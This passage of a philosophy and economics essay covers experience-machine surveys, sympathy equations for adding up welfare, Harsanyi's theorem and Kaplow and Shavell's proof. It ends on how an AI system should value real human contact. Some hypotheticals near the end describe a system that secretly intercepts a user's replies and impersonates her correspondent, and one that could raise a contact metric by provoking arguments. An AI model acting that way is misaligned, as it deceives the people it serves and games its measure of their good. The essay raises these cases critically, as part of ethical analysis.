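Rubin and colleagues also found that people looking for emotional engagement tended to choose a human over an AI. That is closer to a preference for a real mind for its own sake, but people may have just expected to feel better after talking to a human. To tell these motives apart, researchers could describe two widows who each receive a letter of condolence every month for the rest of their lives. Both believe that an old friend writes the letters, and both take equal comfort from them, but a program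 writes one widow's letters. Participants could then say which woman, if either, was better off. If most chose the woman with the real friend, expected comfort could not explain their choice.

### What hedonists can explain

Status quo bias probably accounts for some of the refusals to enter Nozick's machine, since Weijers's changes to the scenario reduced them. It does not explain why nine in ten people chose reality for Boris in Rowland's study, where he had spent half his life in the machine and half in reality and had to start a new life whichever he chose. It is even less relevant to the businessman, who makes no choice.

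Distrust of the machine also partly explains why people refuse it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 34 per cent of those who refused Nozick's offer in Weijers's study ignored some part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine might break down. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of other people either ignored something in the story or added something to it. Some refused because of other people, including one philosopher who wrote that his girlfriend would be sad.

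In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill, and the share of people who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. Perhaps people trusted pills more than electrodes. But a pill that only lifts a person's mood also leaves her with her real family, so people who value real contact have less reason to refuse it. We can't tell from the experiment which of these changes made the difference.

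Distrust can't explain pity for the businessman either, because his story contains no machine. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism, have a better explanation. They think that when two lives feel the same, people prefer the real one because it does more good for others. That may be true of a life spent making scientific discoveries, but it is less plausible for the businessman, who could do as much for his customers and his town whether or not his wife loved him.

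None of these experiments weakens Sidgwick and Rawlette's explanation that caring about truth and friendship for their own sakes usually makes people happier. People brought up to care about them this way would pity the businessman and choose reality for Boris whether or not real affection is good in itself.

Researchers also could not settle the matter by studying the businessman himself. He would fill in every questionnaire exactly as a man with a loving family would, and a brain scan would show the same contentment. If they told him the truth and asked whether he minded, he would be answering as a man who now felt betrayed. They could ask other people whether he was missing something, but even if everyone agreed that he was, they might all be wrong.

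They might also agree for different reasons. Some may think the deception is bad for the businessman, others that his wife wrongs him, and others that a marriage with love on both sides is better in itself. A survey could show which of these views people hold, but not which view is right.

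## Whether welfare can be added up when people care about one another

Even if we knew exactly how much the businessman's marriage was worth to him and to his wife, a utilitarian would still have to add the two figures. His happiness might then count twice, once in his own figure and again in hers, because she is happier when he is happy.

### Sympathy in two equations

Ann and Ben are friends. Let $x_A$ stand for what Ann enjoys on her own account, such as meals, sleep and music, and $x_B$ for what Ben enjoys on his. Each also takes on a share of the other's welfare, $a$ in Ann's case and $b$ in Ben's:

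$$U_A = x_A + aU_B, \qquad U_B = x_B + bU_A.$$

If we substitute the second equation into the first, we get $U_A = x_A + ax_B + abU_A$. Collecting the terms in $U_A$, and doing the same for Ben, gives

$$U_A = \frac{x_A + ax_B}{1 - ab}, \qquad U_B = \frac{x_B + bx_A}{1 - ab}.$$

Suppose Ann and Ben each take on half of the other's welfare, and Ann's own enjoyment is 10 while Ben's is 4. Then $1 - ab$ is 0.75, so Ann's welfare is 12 ÷ 0.75 = 16 and Ben's is 9 ÷ 0.75 = 12. Together they have 14 units of enjoyment but 28 units of welfare.

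The other 14 units come from sympathy. In the first round, Ann gains 2 from Ben's enjoyment and he gains 5 from hers, a total of 7. Each then gains half of what the other has just gained, which adds 3.5, and so on. Together with the original 14, these gains form the series 14 + 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + …, which adds up to 28.

In the same way, one more unit of enjoyment for Ann adds 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2, to the total, while one more unit for Carl, whom nobody cares about, adds only 1.

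The formula makes sense only if $ab$ is below 1. If Ann and Ben each took on all of the other's welfare, substitution would give $U_A = 14 + U_A$, which has no solution. If each took on twice the other's welfare, the formula would put Ann at −6 and Ben at −8, making two devoted friends with pleasant lives miserable. In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, the economist Theodore Bergstrom (1999) studied when equations like these have a single solution for larger groups. Sympathies must be weaker in larger groups. If four friends each enjoy 10 and take on half the welfare of each of the other three, then $U = 10 + 1.5U$, which puts each of them at −20. Their welfare comes out positive only if each takes on less than a third of each friend's welfare.

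### Whether the total counts anything twice

Whether Ann and Ben have 28 units of welfare depends on what the numbers measure. If they measure feelings, Ann's gladness at Ben's good day is separate from his own, and a hedonist should count it. Sidgwick did this when he listed the "sympathetic echo" among the pleasures of affection. But the equations assume an endless series of echoes. Ann may well be glad that Ben is glad that she is enjoying herself, but after a few more rounds the feelings probably stop. If only the first echo is real, the total is 21.

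The figures for enjoyment may already include the gladness. If a researcher asks Ann how happy she is, her answer will reflect her pleasure in Ben's good day. Adding half of Ben's answer to hers would then count that pleasure twice, and the right total would be 14.

If the numbers measure how far people get what they want, it is harder to say whether Ben's good day is counted twice. Ben wants a good day and Ann wants him to have one, so his good day fulfils two people's desires. Parfit's Success Theory would leave out Ann's desire because that desire is about Ben's life. A theory that counts every desire would include it, and its defenders could say that nothing is counted twice because there are two desires.

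When $a = b$, total welfare is $(x_A + x_B)/(1 - a)$, which for Ann and Ben is twice their total enjoyment. If everyone had ties like theirs, adding up welfare would rank outcomes just as adding up enjoyment does. The two rankings can differ when some people have more friends than others. Suppose a nurse has one dose of painkiller, which would give Ann 1 unit of relief or Carl 1.9. Giving it to Ann adds 2 units to total welfare because Ben cares about her, while giving it to Carl adds only 1.9 because nobody loves him. A nurse who maximizes total welfare would therefore give the dose to Ann, even though it would relieve Carl more.

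The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, which are about what a person gets himself, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. Suppose a town can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. If people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes, each swimmer benefits from his admirers' preferences as well as his own. Dworkin called this a form of double counting. He thought it violated the utilitarian commitment to treat everyone as an equal, because a person's share would then depend on how much other people liked or respected him.

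### Malice

The equations also work with negative numbers. If Ben hates Ann, his welfare goes down when hers goes up. The table shows how one more unit of enjoyment for Ann then changes total welfare, assuming nobody cares about her enemies.

| How others feel about Ann | Change in total welfare |
|---|---|
| Nobody cares about her | 1 |
| Ben takes on half her welfare, and she is indifferent to him | 1.5 |
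| She and Ben each take on half of the other's welfare | 2 |
| One enemy loses half of whatever she gains | 0.5 |
| Three enemies each lose half of whatever she gains | −0.5 |

In the last row, a utilitarian who adds up these figures should make Ann worse off, even if others gain only the satisfaction of seeing her suffer.

In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, the legal scholar Chang (2000) discusses a similar example by Bernard Williams. A prejudiced majority finds even knowing that a small minority lives among them very disagreeable, and a utilitarian calculation might favour removing the minority. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied to such examples that no actual Nazis had desires strong enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. He added that we shouldn't test a theory on fantastic cases, since ordinary moral principles were never meant for them. Chang answered that the desires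 need not be strong if enough people have them. If each of Ann's enemies loses only a hundredth of what she gains, 101 of them are enough to make the total change negative. Such cases are not fantastic, since some small minorities do have a great many hostile neighbours.

John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism in an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, wanted to exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social welfare. He thought that our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help him hurt another. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality", because his hostile desires don't count towards social welfare. On this view, the politician's wish for his beaten rival to see him gloating adds nothing to the total.

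Harsanyi's rule requires more information than the amount of welfare each person has. Chang describes two outcomes that Sen imagined for a society of two people. In one, the government takes money from the richer person and gives it to the poorer. In the other, it lets the poorer person torture the richer one for pleasure. Each person has the same level of welfare in both outcomes. Anyone who finds the second outcome worse has to consider where the welfare came from, but under welfarism only the levels of welfare count.

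Utilitarians can avoid this by changing what they mean by utility. Sen and Williams report that the economist James Mirrlees proposed ignoring some of the distress a person feels about others when that person could simply decide not to feel it. Peter Hammond, another economist, went further and accepted a measure of "utility" that might have little to do with what people prefer. Sen and Williams ask how far utilitarians can change the meaning of utility and still call their theory utilitarianism.

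### Leaving out friendship as well

Harsanyi's reason for excluding malice doesn't apply to affection, which is a form of goodwill. Dworkin's reason applies to both, because Carl loses the painkiller whether other people hate him or merely love somebody else. But if we leave out every preference about other people, we may discard what people care about most. The total would count the mother's desire for food and sleep but not her desire for her son's happiness, even though she would give up food and sleep to make him happy.

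Less is left out than this suggests, because the son's happiness still counts once, as part of his own welfare. If the mother's gladness is a feeling, it counts too, since a hedonist includes pleasures about other people. We leave out only her *wish* for his happiness, apart from anything she feels. That omission matters little to Bentham but a great deal to Harsanyi, who thought welfare consisted in people getting what they prefer. One of his arguments against hedonism was that when he gave a friend a present, he mainly wanted to please the friend. He also assumed that most people give extra weight to the interests of their family and friends, so the individual figures he added up already reflected their affection for others.

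Wishes are also hard to sort into personal and external ones. The mother's wish that her son be happy is external, and her wish for a larger kitchen is personal. But if she wants to have dinner with him and wants him to enjoy it, she wants something for herself that she can't have unless he gets something too. Dworkin admitted that the two kinds are sometimes impossible to separate. Among his examples was a white student who wants white classmates because of what he thinks of Black people. A rule strict enough to exclude that student's preference might also exclude the mother's wish for dinner with her son, unless we also consider, as Harsanyi did, whether the attitude behind a preference is decent.

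A less drastic solution is to keep external preferences but give them less weight. Sen and Williams point out that this, too, means giving up welfarism, because two equally strong preferences would then count differently.

### Alice, Bob and the larger apartment

Economists face this problem in practice when they compare a public project's benefits with its costs. Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, illustrates it with a couple, Alice and Bob, who keep separate budgets. For an extra $250 a month, they can move to an apartment with a study for her and a lounge for him. Each would pay $100 a month for their own extra room and $50 for the other to have one. The benefits are $200 if we count only what each would pay for their own room and $300 if we also count what each would pay for the other's, so they should move only if we count their concern for each other.

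Suppose they take it and split the rent. Alice pays $125 for a study worth $100 to her, so she loses $25. Bob loses $25 on his lounge. Since Alice cares half as much about Bob's gains and losses as about her own, his loss costs her another $12.50. Both of them are $37.50 worse off. In general, if the extra rent is $p$, each gains

$$\left(100 - \frac{p}{2}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\left(100 - \frac{p}{2}\right) = 150 - \frac{3p}{4},$$

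which is positive only if $p$ is below $200. That is exactly the sum of what the two rooms are worth to the people who will use them.

The $300 was wrong because it included Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge but not her distress at his rent. Once we count both, her concern for him no longer affects whether they should move.

Larger projects can produce larger mistakes of the same kind. Bergstrom describes a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, in which people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. Some of them may have forgotten that everyone else in the state would have to pay too.

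Surveys about wildlife often have the same ambiguity. Suppose an economist asks a household how much it would pay to increase the number of whooping cranes by a tenth. The household may think the increase depends on its contribution alone, or it may imagine a tax that everyone pays. Bergstrom expects people who care about others to give a much higher figure in the first case, and argues that a benefit-cost study needs the second figure.

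He also proved a more general result about people who care about each other and accept each person's own view of what is good for them. If a project's private benefits add up to more than its cost, the cost can be divided so that somebody gains and nobody loses. Everyone can gain privately, and those who care about others will be glad of the others' gains too.

The reverse isn't always true. Suppose a rich mother could pay $100 for a heater that is worth only $80 to her poor son, so the private benefits are less than the cost. If $100 means very little to her and the heater makes a big difference to him, both may still prefer that she buy it. Giving him the $100 would be better still. Bergstrom therefore also considered cases where nobody could make everyone better off just by moving money around. In those cases, under some further assumptions, we can tell correctly from private benefits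 whether to have more or less of a public good.

The result also depends on people respecting each other's preferences. A father may want a crash barrier on his daughter's road and not care that she will have to give up a holiday to pay the tax. Bergstrom reports that another economist, Michael Jones-Lee, studied this kind of concern and found that the right measure then lies between the private total and the total that includes concern for others. A third economist, Michael Hanemann, objected that concern for others is as legitimate a reason to value something as any other. Bergstrom could agree, since he leaves out such concern only where its effects on benefits and costs balance. A later paper, *Citizen Preferences and BCA*, extends Bergstrom's model to include it, using what people would pay if they did not know which place in society they would have, so that their altruism and their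 views about fair shares both count.

None of this settles whether Ann's relief should count for more than Carl's. Bergstrom's test shows only whether a project *could* benefit everyone. He regards it as a first step, after which someone must find out who will actually pay.

### What the equations leave out

In the sympathy equations, Ann's welfare depends on Ben's, whether or not she knows how he is. If $U_B$ rises, $U_A$ rises too, even if the two friends have lost touch. The equations imply that the son's happiness raised his mother's welfare throughout the year of silence, even though she was lying awake.

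We could replace $U_B$ in Ann's equation with what she *believes* Ben's welfare to be. That would explain the mother's sleepless nights, but a forged letter would then be worth as much to her as a real one. To distinguish them, we would have to add a separate term:

$$U_m = x_m + aU_s + ck.$$

Here $k$ is 1 if the mother knows that her son is happy and 0 if she doesn't, and $c$ is what knowing is worth to her. As the two letters showed, we can't calculate $k$ from the other quantities.

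Sympathy of this kind is close to a compound private value by Wolff's standards, because we can work out everything else from each person's private enjoyment and the two weights. Adding sympathy to an economic model of selfish people makes them kinder, but does not by itself give them any wish to know or understand one another.

### Harsanyi's theorem

So far we have asked what to put into the sum, but not why anyone should add up welfare at all. Bentham gave no argument for it. Harsanyi offered one in 1955 that is still the best known. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it in terms of which outcomes are better, instead of which ones people prefer. The argument concerns lotteries, which are any prospects with known chances, such as an even chance of being happy or miserable. It has three premises:

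1. The ranking of lotteries from better to worse *overall* follows expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. We can give each outcome a number, multiply it by its chance and add up the results.
2. The ranking of lotteries from better to worse *for each person* follows the same theory.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

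The theorem says that overall goodness must then be a sum of individual utilities:

$$W = a_1U_1 + a_2U_2 + \dots + a_nU_n,$$

where every weight is positive. Harsanyi added a fourth premise, that we should treat everyone alike, which makes the weights equal.

An example with two coin tosses shows how addition follows from premises that don't mention it. In this example, (10, 0) stands for an outcome where Ann's utility is 10 and Ben's is 0.

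| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Ann's expected utility | Ben's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 5 | 5 |
| Together | (10, 10) | (0, 0) | 5 | 5 |

The two lotteries are equally good for Ann and equally good for Ben, so by the third premise they are equally good overall. By the first premise, we can work out how good each lottery is by averaging its outcomes. It follows that

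$$W(10, 0) + W(0, 10) = W(10, 10) + W(0, 0).$$

If we set $W(0, 0)$ at zero, the value of both being happy equals the value of only Ann being happy plus the value of only Ben being happy, with nothing added for their being happy together.

This is also where many people object. The relative who thinks it unfair for either mother or son to be happy without the other would prefer the second lottery, because it guarantees that they will be equally well off, while the first guarantees that they won't. As Greaves notes, anyone who thinks equality is valuable in itself has a reason to reject the third premise when it applies to lotteries. Other critics accept that individuals should maximise expected utility but doubt that overall goodness must work the same way.

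Sen and another economist, John Weymark, raised a different objection. The theorem uses numbers that represent how someone ranks risky prospects. In Harsanyi's own example, a man pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000, which implies that winning matters to him about a thousand times as much as losing $5. Sen and Weymark asked why such numbers should measure how well off he is. If they don't, the theorem adds up something other than welfare. Greaves answers that "well-being" had no exact unit before economists developed such scales, so Harsanyi was choosing one reasonable way to make a vague word precise, not confusing his numbers with some other definite quantity. Her defence concerns the size of the units and would apply equally to felt and to wide welfare.

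The theorem also doesn't prevent double counting if the utilities include sympathy. Suppose Ben's utility includes half of Ann's welfare, and she is indifferent to him. A unit of her enjoyment then adds 1.5 to the total, while a unit of his adds 1. Giving her utility half the weight of his would correct this. The first three premises allow that, but Harsanyi's fourth rules it out, so Harsanyi would have to remove the sympathy from the utilities before adding them.

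### Why the two letters must be equally good

The theorem's individualism comes entirely from its third premise. The first two concern risk and don't relate what is good overall to what is good for individuals, so a philosopher who believed that a language or a nation had a good of its own could accept both.

That premise includes Pareto indifference, the principle that two outcomes are equally good overall if they are equally good for everyone. Each is then at least as good as the other for everyone, and so at least as good overall. Pareto indifference is enough to exclude the extra 4 in our example of Moore's organic wholes, unless Ann or Ben is better off for it.

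Pareto indifference also makes the true letter and the forged one equally good overall if only felt welfare counts and nobody else is affected. Anyone who ranks the true letter higher must therefore either reject Pareto indifference or broaden the definition of welfare so that the true letter is better *for* the mother.

Harsanyi would probably have taken the first course. If the mother prefers knowing to being right by luck, the true letter gives her more of what she prefers, so it ranks higher under his theorem. Interpersonal values can therefore enter a utilitarian sum, but only as something one person prefers. If the mother did not care how she came to be right, her knowledge would add nothing to the total.

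### Kaplow and Shavell's proof

Pareto indifference applies only when nobody is better or worse off, but the Harvard economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell tried to show that rejecting it has consequences beyond those cases. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001), they argued that anyone who gives weight to something besides individual welfare must sometimes prefer an outcome that is worse for everyone. This would violate the Pareto principle, the rule that one outcome is better than another if everybody prefers it.

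Their proof is short, and we can follow it with the two letters. Suppose you think the outcome with the true letter, $T$, is better than the outcome with the forged one, $F$, although everyone is equally well off in both:

$$W(T) > W(F).$$

Suppose everybody in the world likes chocolate, and let $F^+$ be the forged outcome $F$ with a little chocolate given to each person. Everyone is better off in $F^+$ than in $F$. Since each person is as well off in $F$ as in $T$, everyone is also better off in $F^+$ than in $T$.

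The proof then assumes continuity, which means that a tiny change in the amount of chocolate makes only a tiny difference to $W$. If $W(T)$ is 14 and $W(F)$ is 12, then adding a small enough amount of chocolate to $F$ gives an $F^+$ for which $W(F^+)$ is no more than 13. You would then have to say that $T$ is better than $F^+$, even though everyone prefers $F^+$.

The same argument applies to anyone who thinks that punishment should fit the crime even when this affects nobody's welfare, or that merit should be rewarded for its own sake. Chang quotes Kaplow and Shavell's complaint that such a person would make everyone worse off, "including any person of possible concern under a notion of fairness", which means even the people whom a principle of fairness should protect.

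### Replies to the proof

Chang replied that a theory can contain several principles, ranked by priority. Suppose we always follow the Pareto principle when everyone agrees, and consider fairness only when they don't, to help decide whose interests should give way. Then we would never have to choose an outcome that was worse for everyone.

In our example, someone who accepts this could prefer the true letter when everyone is equally well off, but would switch to the forged one as soon as everyone got a crumb of chocolate with it. The proof doesn't apply to this rule because the rule violates continuity, since its ranking jumps when the amount of chocolate rises from zero to a tiny amount. Chang's second reply, *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), concluded that Kaplow and Shavell had refuted only theories that satisfy their conditions, including continuity.

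The rule gives real contact very little weight whenever the Pareto principle applies. A tiny gain in welfare for each person outweighs it, however much anyone thinks a true friendship is worth apart from people's welfare. Real contact could still matter a great deal when people's interests conflict, for example if the forger would lose money by sending the son's real letter.

Woo (2018), in *Kaplow–Shavell welfarism without continuity*, agreed that the continuity assumption was a problem and rebuilt the proof on a weaker assumption, which rules out methods that magnify small errors. For example, under the crumb rule, a planner who slightly misjudged the amount of chocolate could get the ranking of the two letters wrong.

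Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Chang published a further reply in 2003 about the meaning of "welfarism". Suppose that one society always chooses the highest total welfare, while another always helps its worst-off member because of its religious history. Within each society, choices depend only on welfare. But the societies differ for a reason unrelated to welfare, so many theorists would say that the method as a whole is not welfarist. The critics pointed out that the proof does not rule out such a method without further assumptions. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed but considered the point irrelevant, because people who believe that punishment should fit the crime want it to do so within their own society, and the original proof already applies there.

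Another response is to accept the conflict and reject the Pareto principle. Sen argued for this in 1970, using an example about a book. Mr A dislikes the book, but would rather read it himself than let Ms B read it. Ms B would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy making Mr A read it even more. Both would rather he read it than she did. But if each may decide what to read, she will read it and he won't. Sen concluded that we can't always respect both individual liberty and the Pareto principle. Chang thought we could if people were free to trade their rights away.

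Mr A and Ms B agree only because each wants to control what the other reads. If we exclude such wishes, as Dworkin proposed, Mr A is better off without the book and Ms B is better off with it, so the conflict disappears. This also matters for Kaplow and Shavell's argument, because what everybody prefers may not be what is best for everybody. The Pareto principle is most convincing when it is about what is good for people, but then we must first decide what belongs to a person's good.

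For the same reason, the proof does not apply to anyone who accepts wide welfare. It can't begin, because if the true letter is better for the mother, she is not equally well off in the two outcomes, and a crumb of chocolate for everyone might not make up for her loss.

The proof is a bigger problem for Moore and Taylor, because each thinks that something can be good without being good for anyone. They could reply that it only describes their view and doesn't refute it. If a culture or a friendship has value of its own, it would be strange to refuse to give up even the smallest benefit to individuals for it. But the more value they claim, the larger the sacrifice they must accept. Someone who thinks that a true letter is worth 2 units beyond anybody's welfare must be willing to make everyone worse off, as long as the total loss is less than 2 units. Someone who thinks that the survival of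 a language is worth a million units must be willing to impose losses totalling almost a million on the people who speak it, even if all of them would rather let it disappear.

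## What this means for the values a system is told to aim at

Philosophers can leave open how much real contact is worth, but someone who programs a computer system to improve people's lives has to choose a value, because leaving contact out of the calculation values it at zero.

Suppose a system can arrange the evenings of Ann and Ben, who have never met. In option S, each of them talks to a program that seems to be a person, and each has felt welfare of 10. In option F, the system introduces them and they become real friends. Each has felt welfare of 9, because real friends are sometimes late or in a bad mood. In option O, Ann reads what Ben writes to her, but the system intercepts her replies and sends him its own. Each again has felt welfare of 9, but only Ann is in real contact with the other.

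| What the system adds up | S | F | O | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt welfare alone | 20 | 18 | 18 | S, then F and O equal |
| Felt welfare, plus 3 for each person in real contact | 20 | 24 | 21 | F, O, S |
| Felt welfare, plus 4 for a mutual relationship | 20 | 22 | 18 | F, S, O |

These figures are made up, so they show only that the choice of theory can change the choice of outcome, not how much friendship is worth.

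The last two rows rank O differently because only one of them counts Ann's contact with Ben. But this difference depends on the size of the bonus. If real contact is worth $c$ to each person, F beats S when $18 + 2c > 20$, which means $c > 1$, and O beats S only when $c > 2$. If $c$ is 1.5, the order is F, S, O, as in the last row, so a programmer who saw only how the system ranked these options could not tell which of the two theories it was using.

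A fixed bonus also stops affecting which option comes first if simulated companions get good enough. If a company improves them until Ann and Ben each have a felt welfare of 13, S totals 26 and comes first in every row.

### Pills and designed partners

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, describes a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock. Stock predicted that pills would one day simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that actual research could not match it. Yudkowsky answered that he would then make sure never to take them.

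Yudkowsky agreed that people tend to do what makes them happy, but denied that happiness is therefore their only reason. Even if happiness were the most important result of every decision, other results could still matter. Reducing all value to happiness requires showing that nothing else about a decision matters, which he called a tough standard to meet.

He did not think that objects have value on their own, and gave the example of a screensaver that makes beautiful pictures nobody sees. In his view, a discovery has its full value only if it is real and somebody enjoys it. This resembles Parfit's proposal that neither half may be worth much alone. It also suggests that, instead of adding a bonus for real contact, the system could count pleasure in a simulated companion at half its strength. Option S would then be worth 10 and F would be worth 18, and S would come out ahead only if the companions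 gave Ann and Ben more than 18 each. If such pleasure counted for nothing, no improvement in the companions could put S ahead.

Yudkowsky also imagined people in a simulation like *Star Trek*'s holodeck falling in love with characters who had no minds. This would disturb him even if the people never found out. He thought it would become a serious ethical issue if anyone gained the power to secretly replace people's loved ones with such characters. He also cared whether people reached a good outcome by their own efforts or because a hidden manipulator arranged it.

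One reader commented that if Yudkowsky values discovery and other people don't, the natural explanation is that discovery makes him happy. The reader proposed treating happiness, by convention, as the final reason for everything people do. But if "what makes him happy" just means whatever he ultimately cares about, the convention gives him no reason to take the pill.

In *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009), Yudkowsky discussed a fantasy about the far future in which people have romantic partners who are designed to please them and are not conscious. He thought romance was probably the most complicated part of human life, because it involves two brains that respond to each other. Each person cares about the other's state of mind, and sympathy also entangles the two minds. If one partner were not conscious, love would involve only one mind, and human life would be simpler. He feared that losing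 even one major value in this way could make human life sterile.

Another reader replied that a designed partner need not be simple, since the world's best chess player might find a computer that isn't conscious a more interesting opponent than any human. This is a good objection to an argument based on complexity, because a programmer could make the companions in option S as complicated as anyone liked. It does not affect the argument about the holodeck, where Yudkowsky's concern was whether the loved ones were really there.

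Yudkowsky admitted he could not argue that his wish for people to stay together should bind someone who doesn't share it. If Ben knows his companion is a program and still prefers it to Ann, neither essay gives the system a reason to overrule him.

A third reader asked whether an unconscious lover is worse than none for people who can't find a partner. In our example, F may not be available. If Ben would otherwise spend his evenings alone with felt welfare of 4, the simulated companion is better on all three ways of counting, because he has no real contact either way. The answer changes only if the companion makes him less likely to meet someone like Ann.

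### Metz's case against machines that maximise utility

Metz, whose general theory gives great weight to sharing a life and caring for others, applies African ethical ideas to machines in "African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility", a chapter in *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (edited by Okyere-Manu, 2021). He thinks utilitarianism appeals to programmers partly because they can imagine giving every pleasure and pain a number and having a machine find the highest total. His four objections to having AI maximize utility depend on relationships to different degrees.

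The first is about human dignity. Two critically injured passengers in a self-driving car will die unless it runs over a pedestrian on the way to the hospital. A car that minimised deaths would kill him. Metz thinks the car should respect the pedestrian's right to life even though both passengers will then die, and someone who placed no value on community could agree.

Metz's second objection is that morality puts family first. A robot in a burning house can save either its owner's mother or a visitor. If the mother is old and ill and the visitor is young and healthy, a utilitarian robot may well save the visitor. Metz thinks a robot should save the mother by default.

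Adding a bonus for relationships isn't enough to get this result, because the visitor may be somebody's mother too, and then the robot preserves one such relationship whichever woman it saves. Metz's rule depends on whose robot it is, while total value is the same for every robot. A utilitarian might reply that people would be happier overall if every household's robot protected that household first. Metz addresses the view that each action must maximise welfare, and sets aside theories that apply this test to rules. He believes many of his objections would apply to them too, but leaves that argument for another time.

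The third objection is about self-sacrifice. A hungry mother has one portion of food, and she would benefit from it slightly more than her hungry son would. A utilitarian must forbid her to give it to him, but Metz thinks she is surely allowed to. For the same reason, he thinks she may set a care robot to save her sick child before her in a fire, even if her own survival would produce more welfare.

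Finally, Metz imagines foreign powers enslaving a small African people to mine minerals for the foreigners' economies. If enough foreigners benefited, a utilitarian weapon would fight for the enslavers. He thinks a just weapon would help the people resist, because a people has a right not to be dominated. This is a strong objection to maximising total welfare, but weaker evidence that a group has a good of its own, since enslaving people already violates their rights as individuals. Metz leaves open whether the rights of a people reduce to the rights of its members.

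Commercial pressure may matter more than any of these theories. *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence* argues that companies adopt AI to increase profits and often treat ethics as an afterthought, and that this endangers African values based on relationships and human dignity. A company that earned money from every hour users spent talking to its simulated companions would have a reason to choose option S regardless of what philosophers concluded.

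### Preferences and agreed standards

Developers have commonly trained chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies and say which is better, a second program learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the chatbot to give replies that this program rates highly. The method is based on a wider approach that treats human values as preferences for a machine to satisfy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises that approach.

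One of their criticisms is that researchers often assume people's preferences are only about themselves. Other people sometimes influence what a person wants only because going along with them is convenient, but a parent's concern for a child is part of what the parent wants. Researchers can represent this concern by making one person's utility depend on another's, as in the equations for Ann and Ben. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this only a partial solution, because the equations don't distinguish good influences from bad ones. If a wife wants only what her husband wants because her whole village taught her to, her utility would depend on his in the same way a loving friend's might.

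They also point out that many systems calculate the value of a whole course of events by adding up a reward for each moment:

$$U = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, a_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the system's action at that time. Because the reward depends only on these two, it is hard to represent wishes that extend over time, such as the wish to keep a promise, unless programmers include the relevant history in the description of each state. The two letters raise the same problem, since both must earn the same reward unless the state records who wrote them.

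Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A good assistant, for example, would respect a person's values when they conflict with a passing request, and would not pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice. The researchers doubt that people will ever agree on a single scale for ranking all outcomes. If one powerful system tried to maximise everybody's preferences, someone would have to decide how to weigh them, and the researchers fear "a tyranny of creator values".

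In Ann and Ben's case, people might agree that no program may pose as a human being. That standard rules out S and O without assigning a number to the value of real contact, and it still lets Ben choose a companion he knows is a program. Korsgaard could accept this standard because the system would no longer act on a reason it has to hide from Ben.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that if people fail to agree, systems could follow standards people *would* agree to, but whoever works out those standards could slip in their own values. The proposal is more convincing for a narrow rule, like the one against posing as a person, than for a general account of how people should live together.

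Some recent writers want to give relationships a more central role. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) claims that a system trained on preferences cannot represent the ethics of relationships at all, because what people owe each other arises from a long history together and is not a preference. This is partly right. If Ben sat with Ann through her long illness, she may owe him a visit when he is ill, even on a day when she would rather stay at home and he would rather sleep. But the claim is too strong, because some preferences are about relationships, such as the mother's wish to know that her son is happy.

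*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) recommends that researchers draw on anthropology and psychology, and treat values as something people construct in particular societies instead of as abstract universals. This would help a system recognise that people in different places expect different things of their friends, but it would not help the system decide what to do when a society's expectations were cruel.

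### What a system can measure

The most practical argument for felt welfare is that people can report it. Ann can say how she feels this evening, but she can't tell whether Ben's messages come from Ben, and neither can be sure how much the other cares.

Developers already find it easier to measure harm than benefit. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports that early language models refused almost no harmful requests, while recent ones refuse more than 97 per cent. One standard test covers 510 kinds of harmful behaviour. The paper, whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI should also support human flourishing, which it says can include close relationships. But it describes benchmarks for good outcomes as "only beginning to emerge".

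However, individual reports are less reliable than they look. Laukkonen and colleagues note that people may prefer flattery to the truth, or more conversation to more insight, so what they choose may not be good for them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that preferences and values may be unstable or hard to elicit. Its example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Raters had to consider whether each answer was helpful, honest and harmless, but the developers reduced all this to a single reward. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* says that many collections of such ratings consist largely of nonsensical conversations, in which people chose the less absurd of two replies.

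One part of real contact may be easier to measure than happiness. In the example, Ann can't tell whether she is talking to a person or a program, but the company that runs the system can look it up. It can't tell from its records whether Ben cares about her, though. If it counted messages between real people instead, the system could raise its score by starting arguments.

### Overriding people for the sake of community

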